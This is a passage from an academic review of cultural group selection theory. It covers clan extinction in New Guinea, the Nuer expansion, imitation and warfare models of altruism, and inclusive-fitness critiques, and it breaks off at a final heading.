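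The route matters because some norms can spread by one route but not by another. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contains an example involving gangs of Maine lobster fishers. Fishers who see a radio antenna on a rival's boat can buy one, but they can't see how another gang keeps its books, so a better bookkeeping method might never spread between gangs by imitation. It could still become common if gangs that used it tended to expand while gangs that lacked it tended to fold.

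In 2003 Henrich classified these processes slightly differently. He left out migration and distinguished conquest from "demographic swamping", in which a group's customs spread because its members have more surviving children. Early farmers probably displaced foragers this way, gradually confining them to land unsuitable for crops. Demographic swamping is slow. If the farmers' annual growth rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the foragers', the farmers take about 4,400 years to go from 10% of a region's people to 90%.

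Boyd and Richerson did not model migration separately until *Voting with Your Feet* (2009). Migration is an odd mechanism for this theory to rely on, because it wipes out genetic differences between groups. It spreads a prosperous group's norms only if newcomers adopt them. Otherwise the group fills up with people who continue the practices that made their old home poor. Good examples are also hard to find. *Re-examining Balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* considers whether rice farmers on Bali moved to places where well-run irrigation gave better harvests. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that they did, partly because property rights made new land hard to get.

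### Clans that end while their members live

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tried to find out how fast a norm could spread when groups defeated and dispersed their rivals. They used ethnographies of New Guinea, where small groups of cultivators often fought one another. One of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, a highland people. The anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had estimated that 35% of Mae Enga men died of war-related causes.

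According to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Soltis and colleagues used Meggitt's records to calculate that 18% of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. At that rate, a clan had an even chance of lasting about 87 years. Elsewhere in New Guinea, they found rates from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%.

Extinction here means the end of a clan as a group. Typically, a clan lost a war with a neighbour, and most of its members fled to other clans where they had relatives. As Richerson and colleagues point out, this rules out genetic group selection, because the losers carry their genes into the groups that beat or outlasted them. If a clan of 400 takes in 100 refugees, a fifth of its gene pool now comes from the losers, and nothing about clan life will reduce that share. But if the refugees and their children copy the majority (with *D* = 0.5), the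 clan's norm rises from 80% to 93% in three rounds of copying, so a group can die out culturally even though few of its members die.

From the extinction rates Soltis and colleagues estimated that a trait which benefits groups would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread throughout a population of groups. A simpler calculation than theirs gives figures of the same order. Let groups without the norm disappear at the recorded rate, and let offshoots of the surviving groups take over the empty land. If *e*₀ is the extinction rate without the norm and *e*₁ the rate with it, the ratio of groups that have the norm to groups that lack it grows each generation by the factor

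(1 − *e*₁)/(1 − *e*₀)

At the median rate, this factor is 1.2 for a norm that prevents extinction altogether. The table shows how long such a norm takes to spread from 10% to 90% of groups, and how long a norm that only halves the risk of extinction takes.

| Groups lost per 25 years | Half the groups are gone after | Norm prevents extinction | Norm halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 1,070 years | 6,800 years | 13,600 years |
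| 16.7% (median) | 95 years | 600 years | 1,150 years |
| 31.3% (highest) | 46 years | 290 years | 535 years |

At the median rate, a norm that starts in one group out of a hundred takes another 330 years just to reach 10% of groups. The shorter times are close to a lower limit, because no real norm makes a clan invincible.

At the estimated rate, ten or twenty such changes could have spread one after another since farming began roughly ten thousand years ago, and more if several spread at once. Societies grew larger and more complex at about this pace over that period, which gives the theory some support. Henrich argues more generally that genetic evolution is too slow to explain the pace of change in human history and rational choice is too fast.

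But wars between clans take five centuries to spread a custom, so they cannot explain one that spread across a region in two generations, or one suited to conditions that have lasted only a century or two. Selection this slow also lends little support to anthropologists' old habit of explaining any custom by its benefit to the group, because there has not been enough time for it to act on so many customs.

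A more serious difficulty is that the ethnographies show how often clans disappeared but, as Richerson and colleagues admit, contain little about which cultural traits the winners had and the losers lacked. If the losing clans were merely smaller or unlucky in their allies, then *e*₁ equals *e*₀, the factor is 1, and no norm spreads however many clans vanish. Soltis and colleagues measured how fast selection could go if norms decided the wars, but the New Guinea data offer little evidence on whether norms did decide them.

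Turchin, who studies the growth of large states, argues that cultural group selection in New Guinea was very weak. Clans there come and go, but whole peoples with their own language rarely disappear, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. Most of the fighting took place between clans of the same people, in mountains and forests where conquest on a larger scale was hard. Turchin's conclusion holds for norms that all the Enga shared, because replacing one Enga clan with another doesn't change how common those norms are. Clan extinction rates are still relevant for norms that varied from clan to clan, but it is unclear from the ethnographies how many such norms there were.

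### The Nuer and the Dinka

Defenders of the theory therefore wanted a case in which they could identify the norm, and they usually cite one from southern Sudan. Around 1820, two cattle-keeping peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, lived side by side in similar country with the same technology. The Nuer were an offshoot of the Dinka and resembled them in most ways. By 1890, the Nuer had expanded their territory from about 8,700 square miles to 35,000, much of it Dinka land. They drove the Dinka off, killed them, or captured them and made them Nuer.

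Henrich lists the differences between the Dinka and the Nuer. The Dinka kept smaller herds, with about nine cows to each bull, and often ate beef. The Nuer kept larger herds, with two cows to each bull, and lived mostly on milk, maize and millet. The largest Dinka political group was the people who camped together in the wet season. The Nuer traced tribal membership through the male line across a much wider territory, so they could gather far more men to fight.

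Raymond Kelly, in *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), offered the fullest explanation of how these differences arose and why they mattered. He argued that the root cause was bridewealth, a bride price paid in cattle, and rejected the usual view that the Nuer had simply run out of land. The Nuer differed from the Dinka over the ideal payment, and this shaped how many cattle they kept and how they organized themselves. In Richerson and colleagues' summary, Nuer bridewealth customs led to larger tribes, which put more men in the field and won. If so, a marriage custom spread because of its effect on war, and this could have happened without anyone intending it.

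Harold Schneider (1988), reviewing Kelly's book, found the account intriguing but difficult to accept. The ratio of cattle to people is crucial to Kelly's argument, and Schneider complained that the book never gives a figure for it. Kelly's model attributes the expansion to the Nuer raising many more cattle than they needed to live on, because they hoped to gain prestige by paying more than the ideal bridewealth. Schneider found it hard to believe that they kept so many extra cattle for this reason.

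Relations between the Nuer and Dinka also included kinship and cooperation, according to Douglas Johnson's *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (1982), which covers more than a century. After the initial conquest, Nuer communities absorbed individual Dinka, and kinship brought some sections of the Nuer closer to nearby Dinka than to distant Nuer. Raids became more selective, and by the end of the nineteenth century some religious leaders were deliberately building a joint community. The familiar picture of constant hostility comes in large part from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who gathered his data in the early 1930s, when the colonial government was trying to keep the two peoples apart.

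Johnson's history supports the claim that a group can shrink while its people live on under another name. It fits less well with the idea that the winners' culture spreads intact, because the Dinka who became Nuer brought religious ideas with them. The larger problem is that the Nuer and the Dinka differed in herds, diet, bridewealth and kinship, and we cannot tell from one conquest which difference produced the outcome. Kelly's explanation may well be correct, and the case makes it credible that an institution can determine which group expands, but the case illustrates that idea more than it tests it.

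### Copying better-off neighbours

People can copy their neighbours at any time, whereas conquest requires a war and swamping takes many generations. Game theory could explain why a norm that benefits the group persists once it is established, but not why such norms are common. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson addressed this gap by extending a standard model of imitation, in which people tend to copy those who do better than themselves, from a single population to one divided into groups.

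A stripped-down version with Mesoudi's payoffs shows the mechanism. Everyone in group A cooperates and punishes defectors, and earns 1.8. Everyone in group B defects and earns 1. In each round every member of B compares herself with one other person, who lives in A with probability *m* and in B otherwise. If that person behaves differently and earns more, she switches with a probability equal to the difference between their payoffs. When a share *p* of group B cooperates, the change in that share per round is

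Δ*p* = (1 − *p*) [(1 − *m*) *p*(0.6*p* − 0.3) + *m*(0.8 − 0.5*p*)]

The part with 0.6*p* − 0.3 comes from copying inside B and is negative when less than half of B cooperates. The part with 0.8 − 0.5*p* comes from comparisons with A and is always positive, because A's cooperators earn more than any defector in B.

If 3% of comparisons are with people in A, cooperation in B rises to about 10% and stays there. People in B keep switching to cooperation, but they do badly among defectors, and just as many switch back. Once the share of comparisons with A, *m*, passes about 5.3%, gains from copying A exceed these losses at every stage, and everyone in B ends up cooperating. At 10%, cooperators are a majority after 17 rounds and more than 90% after 29. If people make one such comparison a year, the whole change takes a generation. By contrast, if war eliminated clans at the median New Guinea rate,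 half of them would last 95 years or longer. Henrich estimates that selection through copying between groups takes decades or centuries.

The size of the common benefit, *b*, affects whether a norm spreads between groups. It cancels out within a group, but a member of B who compares the two groups sees the full benefit that A receives. If *b* falls from 1 to 0.3, A is only slightly richer than B, and *m* must exceed about 20% for B to adopt A's norm. If *b* is less than the cost of cooperating, A is poorer than B, and B's members have no reason to copy it. Punishment can therefore maintain any behaviour within a group, but copying based on results spreads only those norms that make a group visibly better off.

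The conditions are still fairly demanding. Some group must already have the better norm and be able to maintain it. Its neighbours must have enough contact with it, and few enough other neighbours. If B has equal contact with ten groups and only A cooperates, outsiders must make up about two-fifths of all comparisons before B switches to cooperation. People must also be able to see what A does and must copy the practice that made it rich. That is easier with a crop than with an institution, because an outsider seldom sees all of an institution's rules and cannot try them alone.

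The first converts' payoffs are also puzzling. A member of B who starts to cooperate gets 0.7 rather than the 1.8 she saw in A, because A's prosperity comes from living among cooperators. This is less than she had before. Jason Collins raises a version of this puzzle in a blog post, *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asking why the trait spreads in the new group unless it benefits the individual, and whether the process is group selection at all.

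In the model, cooperation does benefit the individual, but only after half the group has adopted it. Up to that point it spreads because people judge a practice by how well its followers live and misjudge what it will do for them. Someone with full information would wait for the others to go first. How often people really make this mistake is an empirical question, and the model assumes the answer. (Critics later argued that copying whoever does best can just as well teach people to harm their neighbours.)

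The term "cultural group selection" will mislead readers who take "selection" to mean births and deaths. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) distinguishes the replacement of one group by another, which is natural selection acting on groups, from copying and selective migration, which are decisions that individuals make. When one village copies another, no selection occurs in terms of biological fitness, so copying cannot by itself make the successful group's genes more common. It is still cultural group selection in the sense that a norm spreads because the groups that hold it do better.

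Copying also lets a group adopt one of its neighbours' practices without the rest, whereas a conquering people brings its whole way of life, good and bad. Henrich imagines three groups, one with an efficient rule of inheritance, one whose members cooperate to put up large buildings, and one whose kinship system can assemble many warriors. Each practice can spread separately until some group has all three and outcompetes the others. Boyd and Richerson's model allows for this kind of recombination. But copying also makes groups more alike. Once every village in a region has the same rules, conquest, migration and imitation can no longer spread some rules at the expense of others until somebody introduces a new one.

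## Tribal social instincts and war, 1998–2009

Conquest, migration and imitation can spread a norm without changing anybody's genes. But a norm that lasts thousands of years also affects who survives and has children. If a village shuns shirkers, people who cannot help shirking will leave fewer descendants. From the late 1990s Richerson and Boyd argued that life under such norms had changed human nature, an idea they called the tribal social instincts hypothesis. In the 2000s the economist Samuel Bowles explored a more direct possibility, that war between groups had selected for genes for altruism itself.

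### From enforced norms to inherited instincts

In *Complex Societies*, Richerson and Boyd propose that humans have two sets of social instincts. The older set, which we share with other primates, suits life in small groups of relatives and familiar partners. The newer set is unique to humans and evolved by the late Pleistocene, the ice age that ended about 11,700 years ago. It suits life in a tribe of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom are not close kin.

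Over several hundred thousand years, people became able to build on what earlier generations had learned, and their groups came to live by different norms. Competition between groups favoured norms that made people cooperate. Group members punished or shunned anyone who broke these norms, and persistent offenders lost allies, mates and their share of what the group produced. Genes that made people easier to socialize therefore spread, including genes for docility (a readiness to accept what others teach), shame, learning local norms, and noticing the dialect or dress that marks a group. People with these dispositions could sustain more demanding institutions, which strengthened selection for the same dispositions. This is an example of gene-culture coevolution, in which culture creates conditions that lead to genetic change, and the genetic change then alters culture.

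The payoffs in Mesoudi's model of punishment give a rough estimate of how fast such genes could spread. Each member of a cooperative group gets 1.8, and a lone defector gets about 1.5. Suppose these payoffs are fitness, and a gene makes its carriers 5 percentage points less likely to break the norm through greed, temper or failure to learn it. The gene then raises fitness by about 0.015, or 0.8%, and would go from 10% to 90% of the population in about 550 generations, or 14,000 years.

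In the tribal social instincts hypothesis, groups with different norms compete, and ordinary selection among individuals favours the gene for social instincts within every group that enforces its norms. The groups therefore need not differ genetically, as they must for genetic group selection. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, add that genetic evolution alone would move groups from one stable norm to another too slowly for the time available.

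Chudek and colleagues call the result a norm psychology, a set of expectations, memory biases and motivations that help people learn local rules and want to follow them. Like punishment, it can sustain pointless or harmful rules as well as useful ones. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, cite experiments in which children pick up local norms and people's reward circuits become active when they follow norms. These findings are good evidence that people have a norm psychology, but they don't show how it evolved.

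Richerson and colleagues looked for further evidence in modern institutions. If people's instincts suit tribes, a state of millions can function only with "work-arounds" that draw on loyalties meant for smaller groups. Richerson and Boyd tested this idea with data on how well different armies fought in the Second World War. But soldiers could be loyal to their comrades because of instincts that evolved in tribes or in much smaller bands, so this evidence does little to show which kind of group shaped those instincts.

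### Bowles's models of war

Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, put the direct possibility into a model. The population consists of groups of equal size. In each generation, a group faces a contest with probability *k*. If it loses it disappears, and if it wins it doubles in size and splits in two. Altruism lowers an individual's fitness by *c*, but groups with more altruists win more often, and λ measures how steeply the chance of winning rises with their share. In large groups, altruism spreads when

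F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − *t*)*c*/(2*k*λ)

The left side is the genetic variance between groups divided by the variance within them. The term *t* stands for reproductive levelling, practices such as monogamy and sharing food outside the family that make group members more equal in how many children they raise. Bowles used data on food sharing among foragers to set *t* at two-thirds, so altruists suffer only a third of the disadvantage they would without levelling.

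He set F_ST at 0.076, the median of 13 estimates from recent hunter-gatherers. He found that war caused 13% of deaths in the archaeological data and 15% in the ethnographic data, compared with less than 1% of male deaths in Europe and the United States in the twentieth century. He calculated that losses on this scale were equivalent to one all-or-nothing contest every seven generations. At that rate, with 32 people of one generation in each group, altruism that lowers the altruist's fitness by 5% can spread, even with the lower value he assumed for λ. Without levelling, the largest loss of fitness at which altruism can spread falls to about 1.8%.

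Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, left out levelling and collected better data on war. He counted ambushes and revenge killings as well as battles, provided that a coalition from one group attacked members of another. In 15 archaeological and 8 ethnographic sources, war caused 14% of deaths on average, ranging from none at Gobero in Niger to 46% at a site in Nubia. Half the groups in any set of contests lose, so the chance of a contest, *k*, is twice the share of deaths due to war. The highest cost at which altruism can still spread is

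*c** = 2*k*λ[F_ST/(1 − F_ST) + 1/*n*]

where *n* is the number of people of one generation in the group. The 1/*n* is the altruist's own share of the benefit from victory.

The best data came from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Bowles had estimates of both genetic differentiation and war deaths for neighbouring foragers. F_ST among them was 0.040. War caused 21% of deaths among the Murngin, which gives a maximum cost of 0.133, and 4.5% among the Anbara, which gives 0.029. Even the lower figure is substantial, because without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90% of a group to 10% in about 150 generations.

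Bowles argued that war was probably frequent enough for human altruism to have evolved this way, but he did not claim to have shown that it did. He also thought the model applied more strongly to culture, where groups differ more.

### Altruism and hostility evolve together

These models assume that wars occur. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles tried to explain war as well, since fighting for one's group is costly and selection within groups should eliminate it. In their model, each person carries two genes. One determines whether the person is altruistic or selfish, and the other whether they are parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. Only parochial altruists fight, because selfish parochials dislike outsiders but won't risk their lives.

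The simulation has 20 groups of 26 people, and a quarter of them move to another group each generation. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with tolerant outsiders. Two groups deal peacefully with a probability equal to the product of their tolerant shares, so two groups that are each 90% tolerant turn hostile 19% of the time. Hostility leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, so if one group has 80% and the other 40%, hostility becomes war 40% of the time. The stronger side wins 70% of those wars, and the rest are draws. A defeat by that margin wipes out the losing group, and the winners' offspring settle its land.

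Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Altruists who are not parochial give up resources for public goods but win no wars. Parochials who lack altruism forgo trade and do not fight. Choi and Bowles's simulation, specified in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, begins with no carriers of either trait, and mutation introduces them. Over many generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruistic, about 15% are parochial, and a quarter of encounters between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, both traits reach about 85%, and three-quarters of encounters are hostile. The population can switch between the states in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

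The warlike state lasts because evenly matched groups avoid war. Parochial altruists mostly fight groups with fewer of them, so the benefits of victory go largely to other parochial altruists. The result depends on small groups and limited migration, which keep the groups different from one another, but not on extreme violence. War in this state kills 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of Bowles's estimate for real foragers.

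Choi and Bowles concede that no one has found the genes in their model. They stress that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's parochialism, so a model of present-day behaviour would have to include culture. Under the tribal social instincts hypothesis, people may be predisposed to notice who belongs to their group, but hostility to outsiders can be a norm that varies between groups.

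### Were the groups different enough?

Bowles's conclusion is sensitive to his estimate of F_ST. *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans* (Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues, 2011) argued that this estimate was too high. Some of the studies he used measured only DNA inherited from one parent, which can be misleading when mostly one sex moves between groups. Many also compared groups that lived too far apart to have fought each other. Langergraber and colleagues instead used DNA inherited from both parents and compared human groups on the same land mass no more than 500 kilometres apart. They did the same for 25 pairs of neighbouring chimpanzee groups.

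The 253 pairs of hunter-gatherer groups had an average F_ST of 0.005, about a fifteenth of Bowles's figure. Only 1.2% reached 0.022, the lowest value Bowles considered in 2009, compared with 8% of the chimpanzee pairs. The table applies Bowles's second formula to the different estimates, with 14% of deaths due to war and λ = 2. It gives the largest net loss from altruism, as a share of fitness, after subtracting the altruist's own gain from victory.

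| Groups compared | F_ST | Largest net cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherers, Bowles's median | 0.075 | 9.1% |
| Arnhem Land foragers, used by Bowles | 0.040 | 4.7% |
| Chimpanzee neighbours | 0.014 | 1.6% |
| Hunter-gatherers with unrelated languages | 0.013 | 1.5% |
| All hunter-gatherer pairs | 0.005 | 0.6% |

When genetic differentiation between groups (F_ST) is 0.005, war can still favour a willingness to fight that reduces fitness by about 5% in groups of 26. But the fighter's own share of the gains from victory offsets most of this loss, so little of the willingness to fight is altruistic.

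Part of the gap may come from the kind of DNA used. Langergraber and colleagues relied on microsatellites, short repeated sequences that vary a great deal within groups, and Bowles had already warned that these tend to make F_ST too low. But this would not explain the comparison with chimpanzees, because hunter-gatherer groups were also less different from one another than chimpanzee groups on a measure that avoids the problem. Chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups, perhaps as often as humans in traditional societies do. If war between genetically different groups were enough to produce human altruism, chimpanzees should have evolved it too.

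Langergraber and colleagues do not regard this as a disproof, because ancient groups may have differed more than recent ones, and a few very isolated populations could have been enough. Still, their figures make the direct genetic explanation look much weaker. The tribal social instincts hypothesis instead requires cultural differences, which Handley and Mathew (2020) later measured in Kenya.

### How common was war?

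Researchers also dispute whether early humans fought often enough for war to affect the evolution of cooperation. Glowacki, in *Myths About the Evolution of War*, describes one camp that regards war as ancient and probably a force in human evolution, and another that regards it as a recent development. The first camp often cites chimpanzees and the second bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are but are not known to kill members of other groups.

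Skeletons provide the most direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Bowles acknowledged that many foragers did not bury their dead, that archaeologists may prefer to publish violent finds, and that a wound seldom shows whether the killer was an outsider. But many killings may have left no mark on the skeleton, since fewer than a third of the arrow wounds that US Army surgeons treated in the Indian Wars reached bone. A more serious limitation is that the remains are too recent to provide much evidence about the hundreds of thousands of years in which the instincts supposedly evolved. Ten of Bowles's 15 archaeological entries are less than 9,000 years old, and none of the dated ones is older than about 16,000 years.

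Twentieth-century foragers rarely fought large battles. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (2022), doubt that these peoples are representative, because farmers or herders surrounded them and states suppressed their wars. They use older accounts from Australia, where everyone foraged until Europeans arrived. William Buckley, a transported convict who escaped in 1803 and lived with an Aboriginal group for decades, described an attack by 300 men. Another account describes the killing of 80 to 100 men, women and children on the Finke River in 1875. These accounts make it hard to claim that foragers never waged war on a large scale, but they can't show how often people did so in the Pleistocene.

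The share of deaths caused by war matters more to Bowles's argument than to Richerson and Boyd's. In his formula, the maximum cost falls in proportion to war deaths. If war caused 1% of deaths instead of 14%, the maximum net cost would be only about 0.65%, even with his own F_ST. Richerson and Boyd's argument depends less on war because norms can also spread by imitation and migration, and people punish offenders in peacetime too.

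### The mismatch hypothesis

Some researchers think that neither war nor group-selected norms are needed to explain human cooperation. According to the mismatch hypothesis, human social psychology evolved in bands of 20 or 30 people, where kinship, reciprocity and self-interested punishment were enough to sustain cooperation. On this view, people who help strangers in a city are misapplying instincts that evolved in those bands.

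This explanation is simpler, but it requires that cooperation was small in scale for most of human evolution. Boyd and Richerson therefore looked for foragers who had cooperated in large numbers, leaving out the settled, unequal societies that many researchers consider unrepresentative. Among their cases are:

- In 1771 an explorer near the Coppermine River in Canada saw between 350 and 600 people using a line of stone markers to drive caribou.
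- About 8,500 years ago, hunters in Colorado drove some 200 bison into a ravine, and the amount of meat they took suggests about 150 participants.
- The Yurok of California built a weir across the Klamath River every year to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir, which they took down after ten days so that fish could continue upstream.
- In the Great Basin of the western United States, where there was on average one person per 31 square kilometres, people travelled up to 90 kilometres to join antelope drives.

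Most of this evidence is from the last 12,000 years, too recent to have shaped human instincts much. For the Pleistocene, Boyd and Richerson cite mass kills of bison in a Spanish cave about 400,000 years ago and a reindeer hunt by Neanderthals in Germany about 54,000 years ago. Goff (2026), in *Cooperation in the Paleolithic*, reports a claim that communal hunting goes back at least 780,000 years. Bones can show that people hunted together, but not how many took part. Communal hunts can also be small. In the Congo Basin, net hunters come from a single band, and each net's owner keeps the animals caught in it.

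Boyd and Richerson admit that their sample is not random, and compare their method to looking for fossils where one expects to find them. The survey can show that mobile foragers were able to cooperate in groups of hundreds, but not how often they did. A hunt is also an easier problem than a battle, because each participant risks less and can expect some meat. Boyd and Richerson note that self-interested punishment works in larger groups when contributing requires little sacrifice. The survey considerably weakens the mismatch hypothesis, since its supporters can no longer assume that foragers cooperated only in bands. It does not show that group competition is the right alternative, and Boyd and Richerson suggest a broader explanation that includes language and intelligence. Glowacki and Lew-Levy (2022), in *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation*, also emphasise reputation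 and reciprocal exchange alongside norms. Later models combine repeated interaction with group competition.

Chudek and colleagues also object that many primates live in small, stable groups with relatives and familiar partners yet do not cooperate as humans do, so life in small groups cannot be the whole explanation. They add that people in some societies hardly cooperate outside the extended family, even where they would benefit, while people in other societies cooperate in the millions. If cooperation with strangers were only a misfiring of small-group psychology, it should appear in every society. A defender of the mismatch hypothesis could reply that local institutions explain the variation, but would then need a theory of where those institutions came from.

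### Where the first norms came from

Critics have accused both Bowles and the supporters of tribal instincts of assuming the cooperation they set out to explain. In Bowles's first model, levelling greatly reduces the disadvantage of being an altruist, but sharing food and restraining bullies may themselves require altruism. The tribal social instincts hypothesis holds that people became willing to follow norms because those who broke them were punished. But nobody could have punished norm-breakers until some people had learned a norm and cared enough to enforce it, and groups could not have competed over cooperative norms until at least one group had them.

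Chudek and colleagues reply that a norm could begin by accident. Cultural transmission is noisier than genetic transmission, so chance more easily moves a small group from one stable norm to another. A prestigious person might start to punish shirkers, others might copy that person, and conformity could keep the practice going. These habits of copying would already have evolved for other reasons. This answers part of the objection, but the first punishers still needed a motive. In a small group, punishers can gain more than they lose by punishing, so the tribal instincts may have grown out of the small-group cooperation that the mismatch hypothesis emphasises.

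Kido and Takezawa modelled the next stage, in which norms exist but nobody yet cares much about them. Groups of 16 people face a collective task 40 times in a lifetime. Each person decides whether to cooperate and whether to punish defectors, weighing the payoff against an injunctive norm (what people ought to do) and a descriptive norm (what most people actually do). Genes determine how much weight a person gives each norm, and both weights start near zero. Groups with more cooperation are more likely to be copied whole into the next generation, and individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring. Half of each group then migrates.

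After 30,000 generations, concern for injunctive norms had evolved to a moderate level and more than 80% of people cooperated, but only if the norm strongly favoured punishment. When the norm valued cooperation as highly as possible and punishment moderately, about 3% cooperated. One likely reason is that people who care about a norm of cooperation make sacrifices while defectors prosper, whereas a norm of punishment leads people to penalise defectors. Concern for descriptive norms did not evolve in populations that started without it. But when Kido and Takezawa assumed that people were already fairly conformist for other reasons, conformity provided a second route to cooperation.

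The model only partly supports the tribal social instincts hypothesis. Its people can already predict when disobedience will be punished and obey accordingly, so caring about norms gives them no advantage over their neighbours, and selection among individuals works against it. Caring about norms spreads because cooperative groups replace other groups and their genes, which brings back some of the genetic group selection that Richerson and Boyd hoped to avoid. Their version works better if people who obey only to avoid punishment often misjudge when they will be caught, because people who feel shame are then punished less often. Kido and Takezawa also set the injunctive norm from outside the model and hold it constant, so the model does not explain how the first norms arose.

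## Objections from inclusive fitness theory, 2008–2016

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich had argued that culture makes large-scale cooperation easier to evolve because it keeps groups different from one another. Several biologists who worked with Hamilton's inclusive fitness theory doubted this. One test was to compare what happens to a helpful trait in the same population when individuals inherit it and when they copy it from others.

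### Genes and culture in the same population

Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008) made this comparison in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, using a model population with a very large number of groups, each with *N* adults. Helping has a cost *C* to the helper and produces a benefit *B*, which the other group members share equally. In each generation, adults have many children, who resemble their parents. A fraction *m* of the children then move to other groups at random, and exactly *N* of the children present in each group survive to adulthood. These adults may then copy one another.

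If nobody copies, the trait behaves like a gene, and the model reproduces a result that Peter Taylor had derived in 1992. Helping spreads only if −*C* > 0, meaning that it must increase the helper's own number of children. The size of *B* makes no difference. This is surprising, because few people move, so group members are related and helpers tend to live among helpers. But the group has room for only *N* adults, and the neighbours' extra children compete for those places with the helper's own. Selection on helping is proportional to

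−*C* + *BR* − (1 − *m*)²(*B* − *C*)*Q*

Here *R* is the relatedness between group members, and *Q* is the average relatedness of the helper to the whole group, including herself. The factor (1 − *m*)² is the chance that a helper's child and a neighbour's child both stay at home and so compete. In groups of ten, with 10% of children moving away, *R* is 0.30 and the last term comes to 0.30(*B* − *C*). The two terms in *B* cancel, which leaves −0.70*C*. Hamilton had expected generosity to be most common where animals hardly move from their birthplace, but in this model the extra competition between relatives who stay at home cancels the benefit of helping them. Something similar can happen between whole groups if cooperative groups mostly compete with one another.

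This cancellation need not occur in real populations, for instance if helping lets a group grow or saves it from extinction. Lehmann and colleagues used the cancellation as a baseline for asking whether copying makes the condition for helping looser or stricter.

The answer depends on what the copying responds to. Suppose first that a trait affects only how many children people have, as a religious practice might, and that adults copy one another without regard to anyone's success. Such copying favours neither helpers nor defectors, but it can make a group much more uniform. If each adult copies a single leader with probability *t*, and otherwise a random member of the group, relatedness in a large group is *t*², however large the group is and however many people move. Helping then spreads if

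*C*/*B* < *m*(2 − *m*)*t*²/(1 − (1 − *m*)²*t*²)

With 10% migration, the benefit has to be about four times the cost when *t* = 0.8 and about seventeen times when *t* = 0.5. Without copying, no benefit would be enough. To this extent, Lehmann and colleagues confirmed that culture can favour altruism in large groups.

### When people copy the prosperous

They got the opposite result when the trait had no effect on the number of children and spread because people copied those with high payoffs. In this version, each person usually considers a member of their own group and adopts that member's trait with a probability that depends on how the member's payoff compares with the group average. With probability *m*, the person considers an outsider instead. The formula is the same as before, except that (1 − *m*)² becomes 1 − *m*, so competition within the group is stronger.

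Ideas can spread to outsiders without the people who hold them moving away. If a neighbour's child moves away, the helper's children have one fewer competitor, but if an outsider copies the neighbour, the neighbour is still there, just as prosperous, and the helper's fellow villagers can still copy him. If a villager gives money to the man next door, the gift makes that man look successful, and people who compare the two will copy him, whether or not he gives money to anyone.

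The table applies the formulas to groups of ten with *m* = 0.1.

| How people acquire the trait | Selection on helping | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| From their parents | −0.70*C* | Helping only if it benefits the helper |
| By copying high payoffs, judged against the group's average | −0.67*C* − 0.03*B* | Harming, if the harm is over 20 times its cost |
| By copying high payoffs, judged against the whole population's average | −*C* + 0.30*B* | Helping, if the benefit is over 3.3 times its cost |

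In the middle row, the benefit to neighbours makes helping less likely to spread. Someone who makes her neighbours poorer looks better off by comparison and attracts more imitators, so selection can favour harming them even when this lowers her own payoff. Lehmann and colleagues did not call this spite, because the harm increases the number of copies of the trait that causes it.

If people judged success against everyone in the population, as in the bottom row, helping a neighbour would not hurt the helper's chances of attracting imitators. Lehmann and colleagues cited evidence that people prefer local information, which makes the middle row more realistic. But the incentive to harm fades as groups grow. In a group of 100, the harm would have to be about 210 times what the person causing it loses, because one person can hardly lower the group's average. The result is a serious objection to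 the idea that copying the successful produces altruism, but a weaker reason to expect harmful behaviour to spread through large groups.

### Conformity in groups that dissolve

In a companion paper, Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, tested the other process on which Boyd and Richerson relied. People in this model live in groups for one generation. The groups then dissolve, everyone mates at random, and the children form new groups by chance. Helping is a cultural trait, while a gene determines how people learn. A conformist in a group where a share *x* are helpers becomes a helper with probability

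*x*⁵/(*x*⁵ + (1 − *x*)⁵)

This conformity is so strong that if two people in a group of five are helpers, a conformist becomes a helper only 12% of the time. Suppose 20% of the population are helpers and everyone conforms. Chance gives a few groups a majority of helpers, but one round of copying cuts the helpers' share of the population to about 8%, even before the cost of helping has any effect. In Lehmann and Feldman's simulation, where only a fifth of people conformed at first, helping disappeared even though the benefit was 100 times the cost. Helping took over when copying was unbiased and the other numbers were the same.

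Copying a leader worked better, since a randomly chosen leader is as likely as anyone else to be a helper, and the group becomes uniform without a bias against rare traits. But natural selection did little to spread the habit of copying leaders. If the habit reduced fitness even slightly, it declined, and helping declined with it. Lehmann and Feldman concluded that people must have acquired such habits for other reasons. Boyd and Richerson believed the same about conformity.

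### Fast adaptation and several equilibria

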